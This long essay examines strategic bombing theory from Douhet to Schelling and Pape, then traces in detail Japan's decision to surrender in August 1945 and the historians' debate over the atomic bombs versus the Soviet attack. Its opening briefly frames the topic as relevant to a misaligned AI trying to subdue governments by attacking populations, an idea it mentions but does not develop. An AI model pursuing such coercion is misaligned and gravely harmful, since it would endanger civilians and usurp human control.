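# Does bombing populations compel surrender? Strategic bombing, Japan in 1945 and the case of an attacking AI

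## What does it mean to compel a government by punishing its people?

Strategic bombing is air attack on a country's cities, economy or government, away from the battlefield. Since the First World War, its advocates have claimed that a government will give in if an attacker hurts its people badly enough, so bombers can win all or most of a war before any army reaches the enemy capital. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, calls airpower strategic when it aims to change enemy policy or win the war on its own, and tactical when it helps soldiers win a battle. The advocates' claim also bears on a newer worry that a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would reject) might try to subdue governments by attacking their populations.

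Japan's surrender in August 1945 is the standard example. American bombers had burned dozens of Japanese cities that spring and summer, and on 6 and 9 August they dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Emperor Hirohito announced the surrender less than a week after the second bomb, before any Allied army had landed on the main islands. Philip Meilinger, a retired US Air Force colonel, argues in *Winged Defence*, his reply to the critics of airpower, that some airmen had expected that bombing, together with the blockade and the land campaigns, could bring surrender before an invasion. He puts the number of Japanese troops waiting on Kyushu, where the Americans planned to land first, at close to 900,000. He also quotes Prince Konoye, a former prime minister, who credited the decision for peace to "the prolonged bombing of the B-29s". But the Soviet Union attacked Japan in the same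 week as the atomic bombs, and the fire raids had gone on for five months without a surrender, so the dates alone cannot show why Japan's leaders surrendered.

### Coercion and its forms

The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes taking something by force from making someone hand it over. An army that overruns a province uses brute force, and needs only to be stronger than the defenders. Coercion uses threats or limited force to make an opponent choose to comply while it could still resist. The Dutch government made such a choice on 14 May 1940, when it surrendered to Germany with substantial forces still in the field. Germany's own defeat in May 1945 was a case of brute force, because its government could no longer organise any concerted resistance.

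In *Bombing to Win*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1996) defines coercion strictly. If the attacker has to destroy the enemy's forces first and dictate terms afterwards, coercion has failed, even though the attacker has won the war. He counts a surrender long before military defeat as an outstanding success and one on the eve of defeat as a minor success. Schelling's definition is looser and includes bargaining between victor and vanquished. Pape's is better for judging what bombing can do, because a helpless government will concede almost anything, so its concession is little evidence of what the bombing achieved.

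What the attacker wants also matters. Deterrence aims to keep an opponent from starting something, as a minefield does. Compellence aims to make an opponent do something or stop doing it. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, coined the word because English had no ready partner for "deterrence", and one of his illustrations comes from June 1945, when President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley in northern Italy. The threat worked. (Pape writes "coercion" where Schelling writes "compellence", which can confuse anyone who reads the two side by side.)

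Schelling thought compelling an enemy was harder than deterring one. A deterrent such as a minefield can be left in place indefinitely, but a government that wants an enemy to move has to set a deadline, make clear how far the enemy must go, and often start the punishment and continue it until the enemy acts. If a man threatens to throw a large bomb unless others move, they may not believe him until he throws it, and then he can no longer offer to withhold the harm. Pape reports a count by Walter Petersen in which 24 per cent of compellent threats succeeded, against 63 per cent of deterrent ones. The gap disappears after controlling for the losses each side expected from a war, and Pape adds that the two sets of cases are not really comparable. The figures therefore only weakly support Schelling's view, which rests mostly on his reasoning.

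Attackers have tried to compel governments through punishment, denial and decapitation. Punishment means harming civilians or what they live on to make resistance more painful, for example by burning a city's residential districts. Denial means showing an opponent that its military plan cannot succeed, so it has nothing to gain by resisting. According to Pape, American bombing achieved this in 1972 by stopping North Vietnam from continuing its offensive in the South, and Hanoi agreed to a cease-fire. Decapitation means attacking leaders and their means of command to change or paralyse a government. Pape treats the 1991 air campaign against Iraq as its first real test.

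A single target can serve more than one of these purposes. Destroying a power station darkens homes and may also slow an arms factory. Pape therefore classifies air campaigns mainly by mechanism, or how the planners expected the destruction to change a government's policy. A raid on a power station counts as punishment if they expected cold and hungry citizens to turn on their rulers, and as denial if they expected troops at the front to run short of shells.

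A threat works only with assurance, the attacker's believable promise that the harm will stop if the target complies. People who expect to die whatever they do have no reason to give way. Schelling takes an example from Herodotus, in which Persian envoys promised the Ionian cities that the Persians would spare their houses and temples if they abandoned their allies, and threatened them with slavery and deportation if they refused.

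### From Douhet to Schelling

German naval officers proposed bombing British civilians in late 1914, when a quick victory on land had begun to look unlikely. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted to concentrate every available airship on London, more to weaken Britain's determination to go on than to cause physical damage. German crews dropped about 280 tons of bombs on Britain in 51 Zeppelin raids and 52 Gotha bomber raids. The British stayed in the war and began their own bombing offensive against German cities.

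That result did little to discredit the idea, because people were comparing bombing with the trenches. Devereaux traces strategic airpower to a desperate wish never to repeat the stalemate of the Western Front. The Italian army officer Giulio Douhet offered a way out in *The Command of the Air*, first published in 1921. He asked his readers to imagine a single bombing unit striking the centre of a large city. He predicted that public services, production and order would break down, and that under repeated attack the people would "rise up and demand an end to the war". He wanted the blow to be as heavy and as quick as the attacker could make it. In a passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine prints, he also counted on the news affecting civilians in cities that the bombers had not yet reached.

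Hugh Trenchard, the first chief of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), held a similar view and was in a position to build the RAF around it. He famously claimed that the "moral effect" of bombing on a population outweighed its material effect by twenty to one. Pape, drawing on other historians, writes that Trenchard expected public opinion to force a bombed government to sue for peace, and predicted that in a bombing duel the French would "squeal before we did". Some in Britain also expected that bombing industrial districts would put people out of work and that the workers would then overthrow their rulers.

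Pape thinks the theory owed much to the RAF's institutional needs. The young RAF was competing with the Army and the Navy for money and independence, and a promise of quick victory without an army on the Continent served its interests. The practical evidence for the theory came from the 1920s, when British aircraft bombed rebellious tribesmen in Iraq and Afghanistan into submission. The tribesmen had no means of defence, and the issues in dispute were relatively minor. The RAF's bombing of Germany in 1918 was a much closer guide to a European war, but nobody investigated it scientifically.

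Colonial policing also worked by a different logic from Douhet's, which relied on the collapse of a whole society. Schelling cites a lecture in which the RAF commander Charles Portal insisted that a law-breaking tribe must have an alternative to being bombed and must be told in the clearest terms what it is. The tribe's leaders were thus given a demand and an assurance that they could avoid bombing by complying, and they could accept the same day.

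Meilinger disputes the view that interwar airmen were disciples of Douhet. The RAF's 1928 war manual defined an enemy's vital centres as its systems of production, supply, communications and transport, and did not refer to bombing the population. He also says that nobody in the leadership of the US Army Air Corps in the 1930s advocated a strategy like Douhet's. Pape largely agrees with him about the American choice of targets, since by the mid-1930s the planners had come to prefer precise attacks on key points in an economy. But in 1939 an instructor at the Air Corps Tactical School, which trained many of the Air Corps's best officers, taught that the ultimate object of all military operations was to destroy the will of the people at home. A companion lecture took New York as a typical great city and worked out how to empty it. Destroying the aqueducts would cause thirst and a danger of fire,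 destroying the railway bridges would cut off food, and destroying the power stations would stop the pumps and refrigerators. This plan relied on precise bombing but was still meant to coerce by punishing civilians. Similarly, the RAF's manual is good evidence of what British crews were to aim at, but weaker evidence of why their chief thought bombing those targets would end a war.

Schelling, writing after two decades of nuclear weapons, explained the idea differently, treating the power to hurt as bargaining power. He argues that making people suffer gains an attacker nothing directly and, apart from sport or revenge, is useful only for influencing someone's decisions. Past suffering cannot do that, because no concession will undo it. "It is the expectation of more violence that gets the wanted behavior," he writes. An attacker's leverage therefore comes mostly from the threat to cities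 it has not yet destroyed.

Pape points out that this fits badly with Douhet. If only future harm counts, an attacker who inflicts the most damage in the shortest time uses up his leverage, and such bombing can work only if people revolt out of grief and anger over what they have already lost. Pape therefore puts Schelling in a separate category, "risk", for campaigns that escalate step by step and hold the worst in reserve. The contrast is less sharp in practice. The frightened people Douhet describes in cities not yet hit are responding to harm still to come, and Pape himself argues that conventional bombs do damage so slowly that an attacker always has more to threaten.

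Schelling judged that blockade and bombing were "not quite up to the job" in Europe in both world wars, and that armies had to win first. He called the atomic bombs "the great exception". In his reading, their political target was "the survivors in Tokyo", rather than the dead of Hiroshima or the factories where they had worked. This is an interpretation of the bombs' purpose, and only the record of what Japanese leaders said and did can show whether the bombs achieved it.

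### The chain and the formula

Bombing is supposed to compel a government by killing its people and wrecking what they live on, which leaves the survivors miserable and afraid. Their misery is then expected to put pressure on the government, which concedes to make the bombing stop. Douhet and Trenchard expected this pressure to come from below, through panic, revolt or public opinion. Schelling thought the pressure could act directly on leaders who care what happens to the country and can see what is coming next.

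Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Schelling gives an example from 1940, when Winston Churchill worried that Londoners might panic under the early raids. A bomb could coerce a Londoner into leaving the city or staying away from work, but for Churchill it was a cause of inefficiency, and a few casualties were not going to change his decisions. Pape most doubts the link between public anger and organised opposition.

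Pape reduces the government's side of the decision to one line:

*R* = *B* × p(*B*) − *C* × p(*C*)

*R* is the value of continuing to resist. *B* is the benefit that resistance could secure, usually control of some territory, and p(*B*) is the probability of securing it. *C* is the cost of resisting, and p(*C*) is the probability of suffering that cost. The target concedes when *R* falls below zero. Punishment raises *C*, Schelling's gradual risk raises p(*C*), and denial lowers p(*B*). Pape sets *B* aside because he thinks an attacker can seldom change it. States value territory out of national feeling and for their security, and bombing does not remove those reasons.

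Suppose a government values what it is fighting for at 100 and thinks it has a 0.4 chance of keeping it. It also thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it will suffer harm it counts as a loss of 30.

| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Value of resisting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 × 0.4 = 40 | 30 × 0.9 = 27 | 13 | Resists |
| Punishment raises the cost to 40 | 100 × 0.4 = 40 | 40 × 0.9 = 36 | 4 | Resists |
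| Cost back at 30, denial halves the chance of success | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 30 × 0.9 = 27 | −7 | Concedes |

These illustrative numbers show the two ways an attacker can lower the value of resisting, but they do not prove that denial is stronger. With a cost of 50 in the second row, the value would have been minus 5, and the government would have conceded to punishment. How much pain an attacker can inflict and how much a government will bear are empirical questions. Pape concludes from his survey of air campaigns that denial is what compels governments in conventional wars, but he makes an exception for nuclear weapons.

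The formula has no term for what a government loses by surrendering, which Pape treats separately. Surrender can bring a forced change of government, the destruction of a society's institutions or even genocide. If those losses match or exceed the losses from fighting on, coercion fails however hopeless the military position. In the third row of the table, a government that expected to lose 10 by surrendering would fight on at minus 7. A believable assurance can lower that 10 without further bombing, while a demand that threatens what the leaders value most will raise it.

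The formula also treats a state as a single decision-maker. Mark Sullivan (1995), in *The Mechanism for Strategic Coercion*, a US Air Force officer's comparison of two theories on the Japanese case, contrasts this assumption with Joseph Engelbrecht's view that government decisions come out of several political processes that often conflict. Engelbrecht argues that leaders give in when the war starts to endanger something they value more than what they are fighting for. Sullivan concluded that coercion probably requires both a failed military plan and a threat to those higher values. His argument rests on a single surrender, so it is more a suggestion than a finding, but it points to a limit of the formula. When cabinet members disagree about the odds, *R* can be negative for one minister and positive for another, and the decision then depends on who can overrule whom.

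## What happened in Tokyo between the fire raids and the surrender?

American bombers burned much of Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945, in the first of the massed fire raids on Japan's cities. By August they had dropped about 104,000 tons of bombs on 66 urban areas, destroyed about 40 per cent of the country's urban infrastructure and left millions of people homeless. After the war the American government sent a team of civilians and officers, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, to measure the bombing's effects. Its *U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey Summary Report* (1946) put civilian casualties at about 806,000 in nine months of air attack, including about 330,000 deaths. Burns were the main cause. The first Tokyo raid alone killed or injured about 185,000 people.

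These totals include deaths from the atomic bombs. William Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, an annotated collection of American and Japanese documents, cites an estimate of 100,000 to 200,000 deaths from the two bombs. If the Survey's total is right, the other raids killed between 130,000 and 230,000 people.

The government fought on, although its chief cabinet secretary, Hisatsune Sakomizu, concluded in a May study for the prime minister that Japan could not continue the war. He pointed to aircraft production, shipping losses, the food shortage and antiwar feeling among the people. On 8 June the leaders met before the emperor and endorsed a policy of continuing the war. The navy's chief of staff later said nobody had proposed peace at the preparatory meeting two days earlier because it was difficult for any one member to do so with so many people in the room.

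### The men who decided

The historian Richard Frank, in *Racing the Enemy Roundtable, Frank on Hasegawa*, accepts an older count of eight men who mattered in the decision to surrender. Six of them formed the Supreme War Council, often called the Big Six.

| Member | Office | Terms he favoured on 9 August |
|---|---|---|
| Kantaro Suzuki | Prime Minister | Surrender if the emperor keeps his position |
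| Shigenori Togo | Foreign Minister | The same |
| Mitsumasa Yonai | Navy Minister | The same |
| Korechika Anami | Army Minister | The emperor's position and three further conditions |
| Yoshijiro Umezu | Chief of the Army General Staff | The same as Anami |
| Soemu Toyoda | Chief of the Navy General Staff | The same as Anami |

The other two were Emperor Hirohito and Koichi Kido, the Lord Keeper of the Privy Seal, who acted as the emperor's political agent and controlled much of what reached him. Historians disagree about how far Hirohito directed the war. Frank thinks he was much more than a figurehead, but notes that the armed forces sometimes flatly disregarded his orders.

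The council's six members had to reach general agreement rather than take a majority vote, and the full cabinet then had to ratify their decision, according to *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946), the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's political history of the surrender. If the six could not agree, they could present the alternatives to the emperor. He could call a conference himself, but the government needed the signatures of both chiefs of staff to request one. The army and navy also named their own ministers, so Anami could probably have brought down the cabinet by resigning. Three members who wanted peace could therefore do very little against three who did not, unless the emperor intervened.

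### A last battle and a mediator

All eight men wanted to preserve the *kokutai*, the Japanese "national polity" centred on the emperor, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. In the narrow sense it meant the emperor and the imperial house, which could survive under a constitutional monarchy. In the prevailing sense it meant a living god who reigned above the political system. In the 1930s nationalists had fiercely rejected an attempt to interpret Japan's existing constitution as establishing a constitutional monarchy. An enemy's promise to spare the dynasty might therefore not be enough to preserve the *kokutai* in the prevailing sense.

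The military leaders hoped to end the war through Ketsu-Go, the plan for meeting the American invasion they expected. They aimed either to defeat the landing or to inflict such losses that Washington would offer better terms, and they meant to leave serious bargaining until after the battle. The Survey counted 2.5 million combat-equipped troops and 9,000 kamikaze aircraft in the home islands at the surrender.

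Togo and others hoped to bargain sooner, through Moscow. The Soviet Union had a neutrality pact with Japan but had announced that it would not renew it. In May the council began to explore whether the Soviets would mediate with the United States, and a former prime minister, Koki Hirota, sounded out the Soviet ambassador in Tokyo without success. In the second half of June, with Okinawa nearly lost, Hirohito called the six together and told them that they needed a way to end the war immediately as well as preparations to defend the homeland. In July the government asked Moscow to receive Prince Konoye as a special envoy. Stalin had already promised his allies that he would attack Japan, and the Soviets replied that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, were leaving for the Allied conference at Potsdam and could not answer until they returned.

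Tokyo never told Moscow what terms it would accept. Naotake Sato, the Japanese ambassador in Moscow, pressed Togo for concrete proposals and urged him to accept unconditional surrender with the single reservation that the imperial house be preserved. Togo refused, and on 2 August he was still explaining that it was "difficult to decide on concrete peace conditions here at home all at once". American codebreakers were reading this correspondence as it went out.

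On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Proclamation. It demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and said the alternative was "prompt and utter destruction". An American draft had allowed for a constitutional monarchy under the existing dynasty, but the final text left this out. Stalin did not sign, so Japan's leaders could still hope for his help.

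Suzuki told journalists that the government could only *mokusatsu* the proclamation, a word translators have rendered as anything from "no comment" to "treat with silent contempt". In the translation Burr prints, he also promised to fight "to the bitter end". American monitors picked up his statement from a Japanese news transmission, and the U.S. State Department's *Issuance of a proclamation calling for the surrender of Japan* says it was apparently the rejection President Truman later referred to. Privately, Togo cabled Sato that the government was "adopting a policy of careful study". The raids continued, and killed more than 10,000 people in the eleven days between the proclamation and Hiroshima.

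### Telegrams, diaries and testimony

Much of the argument over why Japan surrendered depends on what a few men thought at particular moments, and the evidence for that is uneven. The decrypted telegrams between Togo and Sato are among the best evidence, because their dates are secure and neither man was writing for historians. But they were official messages, and Burr suggests that Togo may have been unable or unwilling to take a soft line in one of them.

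The telegrams about Konoye's mission differ sharply from his testimony. After the war, he testified that Hirohito had secretly instructed him on 12 July to accept any terms he could get. But in a cable that the Americans decrypted within days, Togo told Ambassador Sato that the emperor was not seeking mediation for "anything like unconditional surrender". Both could be true, because Hirohito might have told Konoye something he would not let Togo put in writing. Only the cable, though, proves what the government was telling Sato that July.

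Diaries have similar advantages. Kido kept one, as did Rear Admiral Sokichi Takagi, Yonai's confidant, and General Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff. Their entries are often terse on the most important matters. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, compares Kido's diary entry for 7 August with his later recollection. Kido wrote in the diary that the emperor gave his view of the situation and asked various questions. He later recalled Hirohito declaring that they must bow to the inevitable and end the war, whatever became of his own safety. Kido had a strong interest in presenting the emperor as a peacemaker, so his later version needs support from other sources.

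Most of the detailed narrative comes from testimony given after the surrender. The Strategic Bombing Survey questioned more than 700 Japanese officials. It could not question Togo, whom the Allies were holding for trial, or Anami, who was dead, and it decided that interviewing the emperor would not be productive. Its task was to assess air power, and this may well have shaped its interviewers' questions. The Survey reports that Suzuki, Togo and Yonai wanted to accept the Potsdam terms at once, but this fits poorly with Togo's telegrams of the following week, in which he was still asking for Soviet help.

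Sakomizu's account also changed between his 1964 and 1973 memoirs, which differ by about two hours on when he learned of the Soviet declaration of war. In December 1945 Suzuki told interrogators that the council had planned for an American landing until "the atomic bomb" was dropped. Hasegawa points out that Japanese does not normally distinguish singular from plural. Suzuki may therefore have meant both bombs, so his statement does not prove that he changed his mind before the Soviets attacked.

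### 6 to 9 August

On the morning of 6 August an American bomber dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. It killed at least 70,000 people immediately, and many more died later. Early reports to Tokyo described enormous damage, but the army would not accept that the weapon was atomic until it had investigated.

The cabinet met on the afternoon of 7 August, the day after Hiroshima. Sakomizu testified that Togo proposed accepting the Potsdam terms. Togo's memoirs mention no such proposal, only reports from two ministers and the army's insistence on further inquiry. In a separate interview Togo said he had passed on the American warning of more atomic bombs. The cabinet sent investigators to Hiroshima and agreed to protest through the Red Cross and the Swiss. Whether or not Togo had proposed accepting the terms, he was still seeking an answer from Moscow. After the meeting he sent Sato an urgent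 telegram, number 993: "We must know the Soviets' attitude immediately."

Togo saw the emperor on 8 August. Hirohito told him that the atomic bomb made it less and less possible to continue the war, and that he wanted to end it as soon as possible. He also spoke of bargaining for better conditions, and historians dispute whether he meant bargaining with the Allies or with Moscow. Suzuki then tried to convene the Supreme War Council, but some of its military members had other commitments, so Sakomizu arranged the meeting for the next morning. In his diary for the same day, Takagi recorded that Suzuki was still talking tough and warning that commanders in the field might disobey an order to surrender, which Yonai thought irresponsible.

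At 5 p.m. in Moscow, late evening in Tokyo, Molotov received Sato. The ambassador expected an answer about Konoye's mission, but Molotov handed him a declaration of war. Sato asked permission to inform his government by coded telegram, but the telegram never left Moscow. The Soviet Union had mobilised around 1.5 million soldiers in the Far East, and its forces attacked Manchuria within hours. The Japanese army defending it had been sending troops and equipment to the home islands since late 1944.

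Officials in Tokyo learned of the Soviet attack from a news agency at about 4 a.m. on 9 August. Aides woke Kawabe with the news at about six. "The Soviets have finally risen!" he wrote in his diary, adding that his judgment had proved wrong and that Japan must fight on. He also sketched plans for martial law and a military dictatorship. Suzuki went to the emperor at about seven. According to the Survey, he decided over the next two hours, with Hirohito's agreement, to accept the Potsdam terms.

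The council met at about 10 a.m., already aware of Hiroshima and the Soviet attack. The second atomic bomb fell on Nagasaki shortly after 11 and killed at least 39,000 people immediately. The news reached the six members in the middle of their discussion. Anami suggested that day that the Americans might have more than 100 atomic bombs and that Tokyo might be next, but he did not change his position.

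Frank regards this as the first meeting at which the six meaningfully discussed terms. They split three to three, though none proposed fully unconditional surrender. Suzuki, Togo and Yonai would accept the proclamation on one condition, that it did not alter the emperor's legal position. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda wanted that and three more conditions: no occupation of the homeland, disarmament by Japan's own officers, and Japanese control of any war crimes trials.

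Suzuki nevertheless told Kido that the six had agreed on four conditions. The National WWII Museum suggests that he chose this as the position all six could accept. Konoye and Mamoru Shigemitsu, a former foreign minister, objected that the Allies would treat such an offer as a rejection, and helped persuade the palace that the emperor must break the deadlock. The full cabinet meanwhile argued until about 8 p.m. Nine ministers sided with Togo, three wanted all four conditions and three took positions in between.

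### The emperor's two decisions

Just before midnight the six met again, in front of Hirohito in the palace air-raid shelter. Kiichiro Hiranuma, president of the Privy Council, which reviewed important foreign policy, joined them. The title of a Japanese archival record, JACAR's *Parliamentary official meeting historical material At air-raid shelter in Imperial Court* (1945), dates the conference from 11.55 p.m. to 2.10 a.m. The Survey puts the start at 11.30 and Suzuki's appeal to the emperor at about three. The archive dates its document to that night, so its times are probably more accurate. Either way, Hirohito decided in the early hours of 10 August, less than a day after the first news of the Soviet attack.

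Each man stated his view, and Anami hinted at civil war if the government gave in. Suzuki then took the unprecedented step of asking the emperor to settle the matter. Hirohito sided with Togo. In Sakomizu's paraphrase, he said that continuing the war would destroy the whole nation and that the military's performance had fallen far short of its plans.

The condition had changed during the meeting, however. Togo had asked for the survival of the imperial house, but Hiranuma, who held the wider view of the *kokutai*, had the condition reworded to say that the proclamation must not prejudice "the prerogatives of His Majesty as a sovereign ruler". The cabinet ratified the decision unanimously, and at about 7 a.m. the government cabled the offer through Switzerland. An emperor with those prerogatives could have obstructed the occupation's reforms, and Washington did not accept the wording.

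Truman halted the atomic bombings that day. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had been preparing to use a third bomb some time after 17 August. The army's chief of staff wrote on Groves's memorandum that nobody was to release the bomb without the president's express authority. The Japanese cabinet did not know about the halt.

The American reply, sent under the name of Secretary of State James Byrnes, placed the authority of the emperor and the Japanese government under the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers. It neither guaranteed nor abolished the throne, and Japanese readers who wanted peace could interpret it as leaving the emperor's future to the Japanese. The text reached Tokyo by radio at about 4 a.m. on 12 August and officially on the morning of the 13th.

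The American reply reopened the argument over surrender. Umezu and Toyoda, the chiefs of staff, sent the emperor a memorandum warning that acceptance would make Japan virtually a "slave nation", and he rebuked them for jumping to conclusions. On 13 August the cabinet split thirteen to three in favour of accepting. That evening the two chiefs refused to sign the request for another imperial conference and spent the night pressing Togo to ask Washington for a clearer answer. Togo refused because he feared the Americans would take the question as a rejection.

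Suzuki bypassed them on the morning of 14 August by asking Hirohito to call the conference himself. It began at 10 a.m. according to the Survey, or at 10.50 according to the government's director of information, who attended and published his account in 1948. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda again argued for making another inquiry or continuing the war. Hirohito replied that the American answer was acceptable and that further fighting would reduce the nation to ashes. He asked the cabinet to draft a rescript, a formal imperial statement, ending the war, and offered to announce it to the people himself. The cabinet then formally accepted the Allied terms.

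This was only half of a surrender. Frank points out that someone with legitimate authority had to decide on it, and then the armed forces at home and overseas had to comply. Messages that the Americans intercepted on 12 and 13 August showed that important parts of the army preferred its destruction to surrender. On the night of the 14th, a group of officers tried to seize the palace and find the recording of Hirohito's announcement. They failed, and Anami killed himself early the next morning.

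Hirohito announced Japan's surrender in a recorded radio broadcast on 15 August, without using the word "surrender". On 17 August he issued a separate rescript ordering the armed forces to obey the decision and lay down their arms. Soviet forces continued operations after the broadcast and seized the southern Kuril Islands. Japanese representatives signed the surrender aboard the battleship USS *Missouri* in Tokyo Bay on 2 September.

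## Did the atomic bombs end the war?

The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey thought "the simple chronology of events" answered most questions about how Japan came to accept the Potsdam terms. But Hiroshima, the Soviet attack and Nagasaki all came within little more than three days, and historians have read that chronology in opposite ways. The best-known modern case for the bombs is made in the historian Sadao Asada's 1998 article "The Shock of the Atomic Bomb and Japan's Decision to Surrender" and Richard Frank's book *Downfall* (1999), which both argue that Hiroshima did more than the Soviet attack to bring about the surrender. Hasegawa has gone through their evidence item by item and thinks the Soviet attack did more.

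Asada argues that only the emperor could make the military leaders accept defeat, and that the shock of the atomic bomb moved him to do it. Frank, replying to Hasegawa, goes further and ranks the emperor's decision above the bombs in breaking the will of the military leaders in Tokyo. The dispute is therefore mostly about what moved Hirohito and the ministers who wanted peace. The most useful period to examine is between the bombing of Hiroshima on the morning of 6 August and the early hours of 9 August, when Tokyo learned of the Soviet attack, because the attack could not have caused any change of mind before then.

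### From Hiroshima to the Soviet attack

According to Asada, Togo asked the cabinet on 7 August to consider surrendering at once on the Potsdam terms, because the new weapon gave the military "ample grounds for ending the war". This would have been a change of policy, since Togo had wanted to seek Soviet mediation before considering those terms. Frank gives the same account in *Downfall*, but Hasegawa points out that Frank took it from Asada. The only source for the story is Sakomizu's testimony, and neither Togo's notes from September 1945 nor his memoirs confirm it.

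The two men argued over this again after Asada reviewed Hasegawa's book in 2006. Asada had cited *Shusen shiroku*, the Foreign Ministry's collection of documents on the end of the war. In *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, Hasegawa objected that only the editor's commentary describes the proposal, not any of the documents in the chapter. Asada replied that the editor, Ken Kurihara, was an outstanding historian who presumably had access to Togo. That is a reason to take the commentary seriously, but it is still not a record of the meeting.

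That same afternoon Togo sent Telegram 993, pressing his ambassador in Moscow for the Soviet answer. Hasegawa says Asada and Frank both ignored it. The telegram shows that government policy was the same after the meeting as before it, but it does not prove that Togo kept quiet in cabinet. He could have raised the Potsdam terms, met the army's refusal and gone back to the only course still open to him. By 2006 Frank agreed that policy had not changed. He accepted that Hiroshima had made the core of the peace party more desperate for Soviet mediation, but he saw no evidence that Kido and Hirohito had reacted in the same way.

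Asada relies on two conversations for the emperor's reaction. One took place on 7 August, and from Kido's account of it Asada concludes that Hirohito was from then on "Japan's foremost peace advocate". Kido gave that account in May 1949, and it contains much more than his diary does. Even Frank does not accept this conclusion, because he thinks the emperor wavered over how many conditions to attach to a surrender.

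The conversation with Togo on 8 August is better evidence. In Togo's memoirs, Hirohito remarks on the new weapon and then says that Japan must not miss the chance to end the war "by bargaining for more favorable conditions now". Asada's English article inserts "[with the Allied powers]" after "bargaining", which makes the emperor sound ready to deal with Washington. Hasegawa found that Asada's Japanese version lacks this insertion, and he argues that it is wrong because on 8 August Japan was trying to bargain only with the Soviet government. He thinks Hirohito was asking Togo to speed up the existing policy.

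One piece of evidence in Hasegawa's own notes favours Asada. After the war Togo told Atsushi Oi, in an interview for the American occupation's military historians, that he had suggested to Hirohito on 8 August that Japan accept the Potsdam terms. When Oi pressed him to say that he and Hirohito had settled on those terms before the Soviet attack, Togo equivocated and finally agreed without much conviction. His account makes it likely that he and Hirohito at least discussed the terms, and everyone in the debate accepts that the bomb made Hirohito want peace sooner. But it does not show that Hirohito had decided to accept the proclamation, and Frank wrote in *Downfall* that Hirohito "still balked" at simple acceptance.

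Events on the afternoon of 9 August support Frank's caution. At about 1.30 p.m., with both bombs dropped and the Soviets in the war, Suzuki told Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, about the offer with four conditions, and Kido at first approved. After Shigemitsu's plea, Kido spent about 45 minutes with Hirohito, and at 5.20 p.m. he reported that the emperor now supported an offer with only one condition. Nobody knows what the two men said. Whatever Hirohito felt about Hiroshima on 7 and 8 August, Kido still approved of terms early that afternoon that Washington was bound to refuse.

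Asada's evidence about Suzuki comes from memoirs Sakomizu published in 1973. Sakomizu wrote that Suzuki called him late on 8 August and said he would give his views on ending the war at the next day's council, now that they knew the Hiroshima bomb was atomic. Hasegawa distrusts this version because its timing is inconsistent with other evidence. Sakomizu wrote that he heard about the Soviet declaration of war at about 1 a.m., but the journalist who phoned him with the news said he rang at 4 a.m. Hasegawa prefers Sakomizu's 1964 memoirs, which put the journalist's call at 3 a.m.

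But the 1964 memoirs also support Asada. In them, Sakomizu passes a scientist's report on the bomb to Suzuki on the evening of 8 August, and Suzuki orders the council and the cabinet to meet the next day "so that we can discuss the termination of the war". If this is right, the bomb had led Suzuki to call meetings about ending the war several hours before anyone in Tokyo heard about the Soviet attack. It is unclear from the passage whether he meant to accept the Potsdam terms or to wait for Moscow. Hasegawa thinks he still hoped for Moscow's help, and cites a biography that dates Suzuki's final decision to the Soviet attack.

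### The three-day wait

The Supreme War Council did not meet until three days after Hiroshima, which is odd if the bomb was such a shock. Ward Wilson (2007) stresses this delay in *The Winning Weapon?* and contrasts it with October 1962, when President Kennedy was meeting a newly formed committee in the White House less than three hours after he learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Truman was on holiday in Missouri when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and he was meeting his senior officials in Washington within a day.

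The delay in Tokyo had practical causes, since the army was waiting for its investigators and some of the council's military members had other commitments. Asada still calls it "criminal". Hasegawa also cites the emperor's aide-de-camp, Shigeru Hasunuma, who testified that the palace did not know enough about Hiroshima on 8 and 9 August for the bomb to make a great impression on the emperor. Asada replies that testimony from Togo and Kido carries far more weight, and that Hirohito, who was a scientist, understood what such a weapon could do.

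Others have attributed the delay to Hirohito's habitual caution. Wilson replies that the emperor could act quickly when he had to. On 14 August American aircraft dropped leaflets telling the public about the secret surrender negotiations. Kido reached the emperor within minutes of seeing one, Suzuki joined them soon afterwards, and they brought the day's meeting forward by two hours. But Wilson goes too far when he writes that Hirohito did nothing after Hiroshima except ask for more details. Even Hasegawa accepts that the emperor told Suzuki to convene the council.

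The council met on 9 August, about six hours after the news of the Soviet attack, but Sakomizu had already spent much of the night arranging a meeting for that morning. This makes the contrast with the long wait after Hiroshima less significant than it looks, though Wilson and Hasegawa both emphasize it. Hasegawa notes that the rules required a new summons, but he concedes that the earlier arrangements made it easier to issue one. The long wait is good evidence that the military members did not treat Hiroshima as an emergency. It is much weaker evidence about the emperor and Togo, who had been asking for a meeting since the 8th.

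### One raid among many?

Wilson attributes the council's calm to the number of burned cities Japan's leaders had already seen by August. By most measures, Hiroshima was not exceptional. American bombers had been attacking a city every other day on average, and had moved on to towns as small as 30,000 people. They attacked 25 cities in the three weeks before Hiroshima, and eight of those suffered greater damage than Hiroshima did. None of the 25 had as many casualties, but the March raid on Tokyo had more. Wilson doubts that destroying one more city would have made Japan surrender when destroying 66 others had not.

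He also compares explosive power, but his arithmetic is wrong. He gives each B-29 a load of 8,000 to 10,000 pounds and concludes that a raid by 500 of them delivered 4 to 5 kilotons, so the 16-kiloton Hiroshima bomb was only three to four times as powerful. But 500 such loads come to between 2 and 2.5 kilotons, which makes the bomb six to eight times as powerful as the raid. The mistake does not undermine his argument, which depends on his figures for damage on the ground. Tons of explosive are a poor guide to how much of a city each attack destroyed, because a single explosion, as he says, wastes much of its force at the centre, and the fire raids did their damage mainly by burning.

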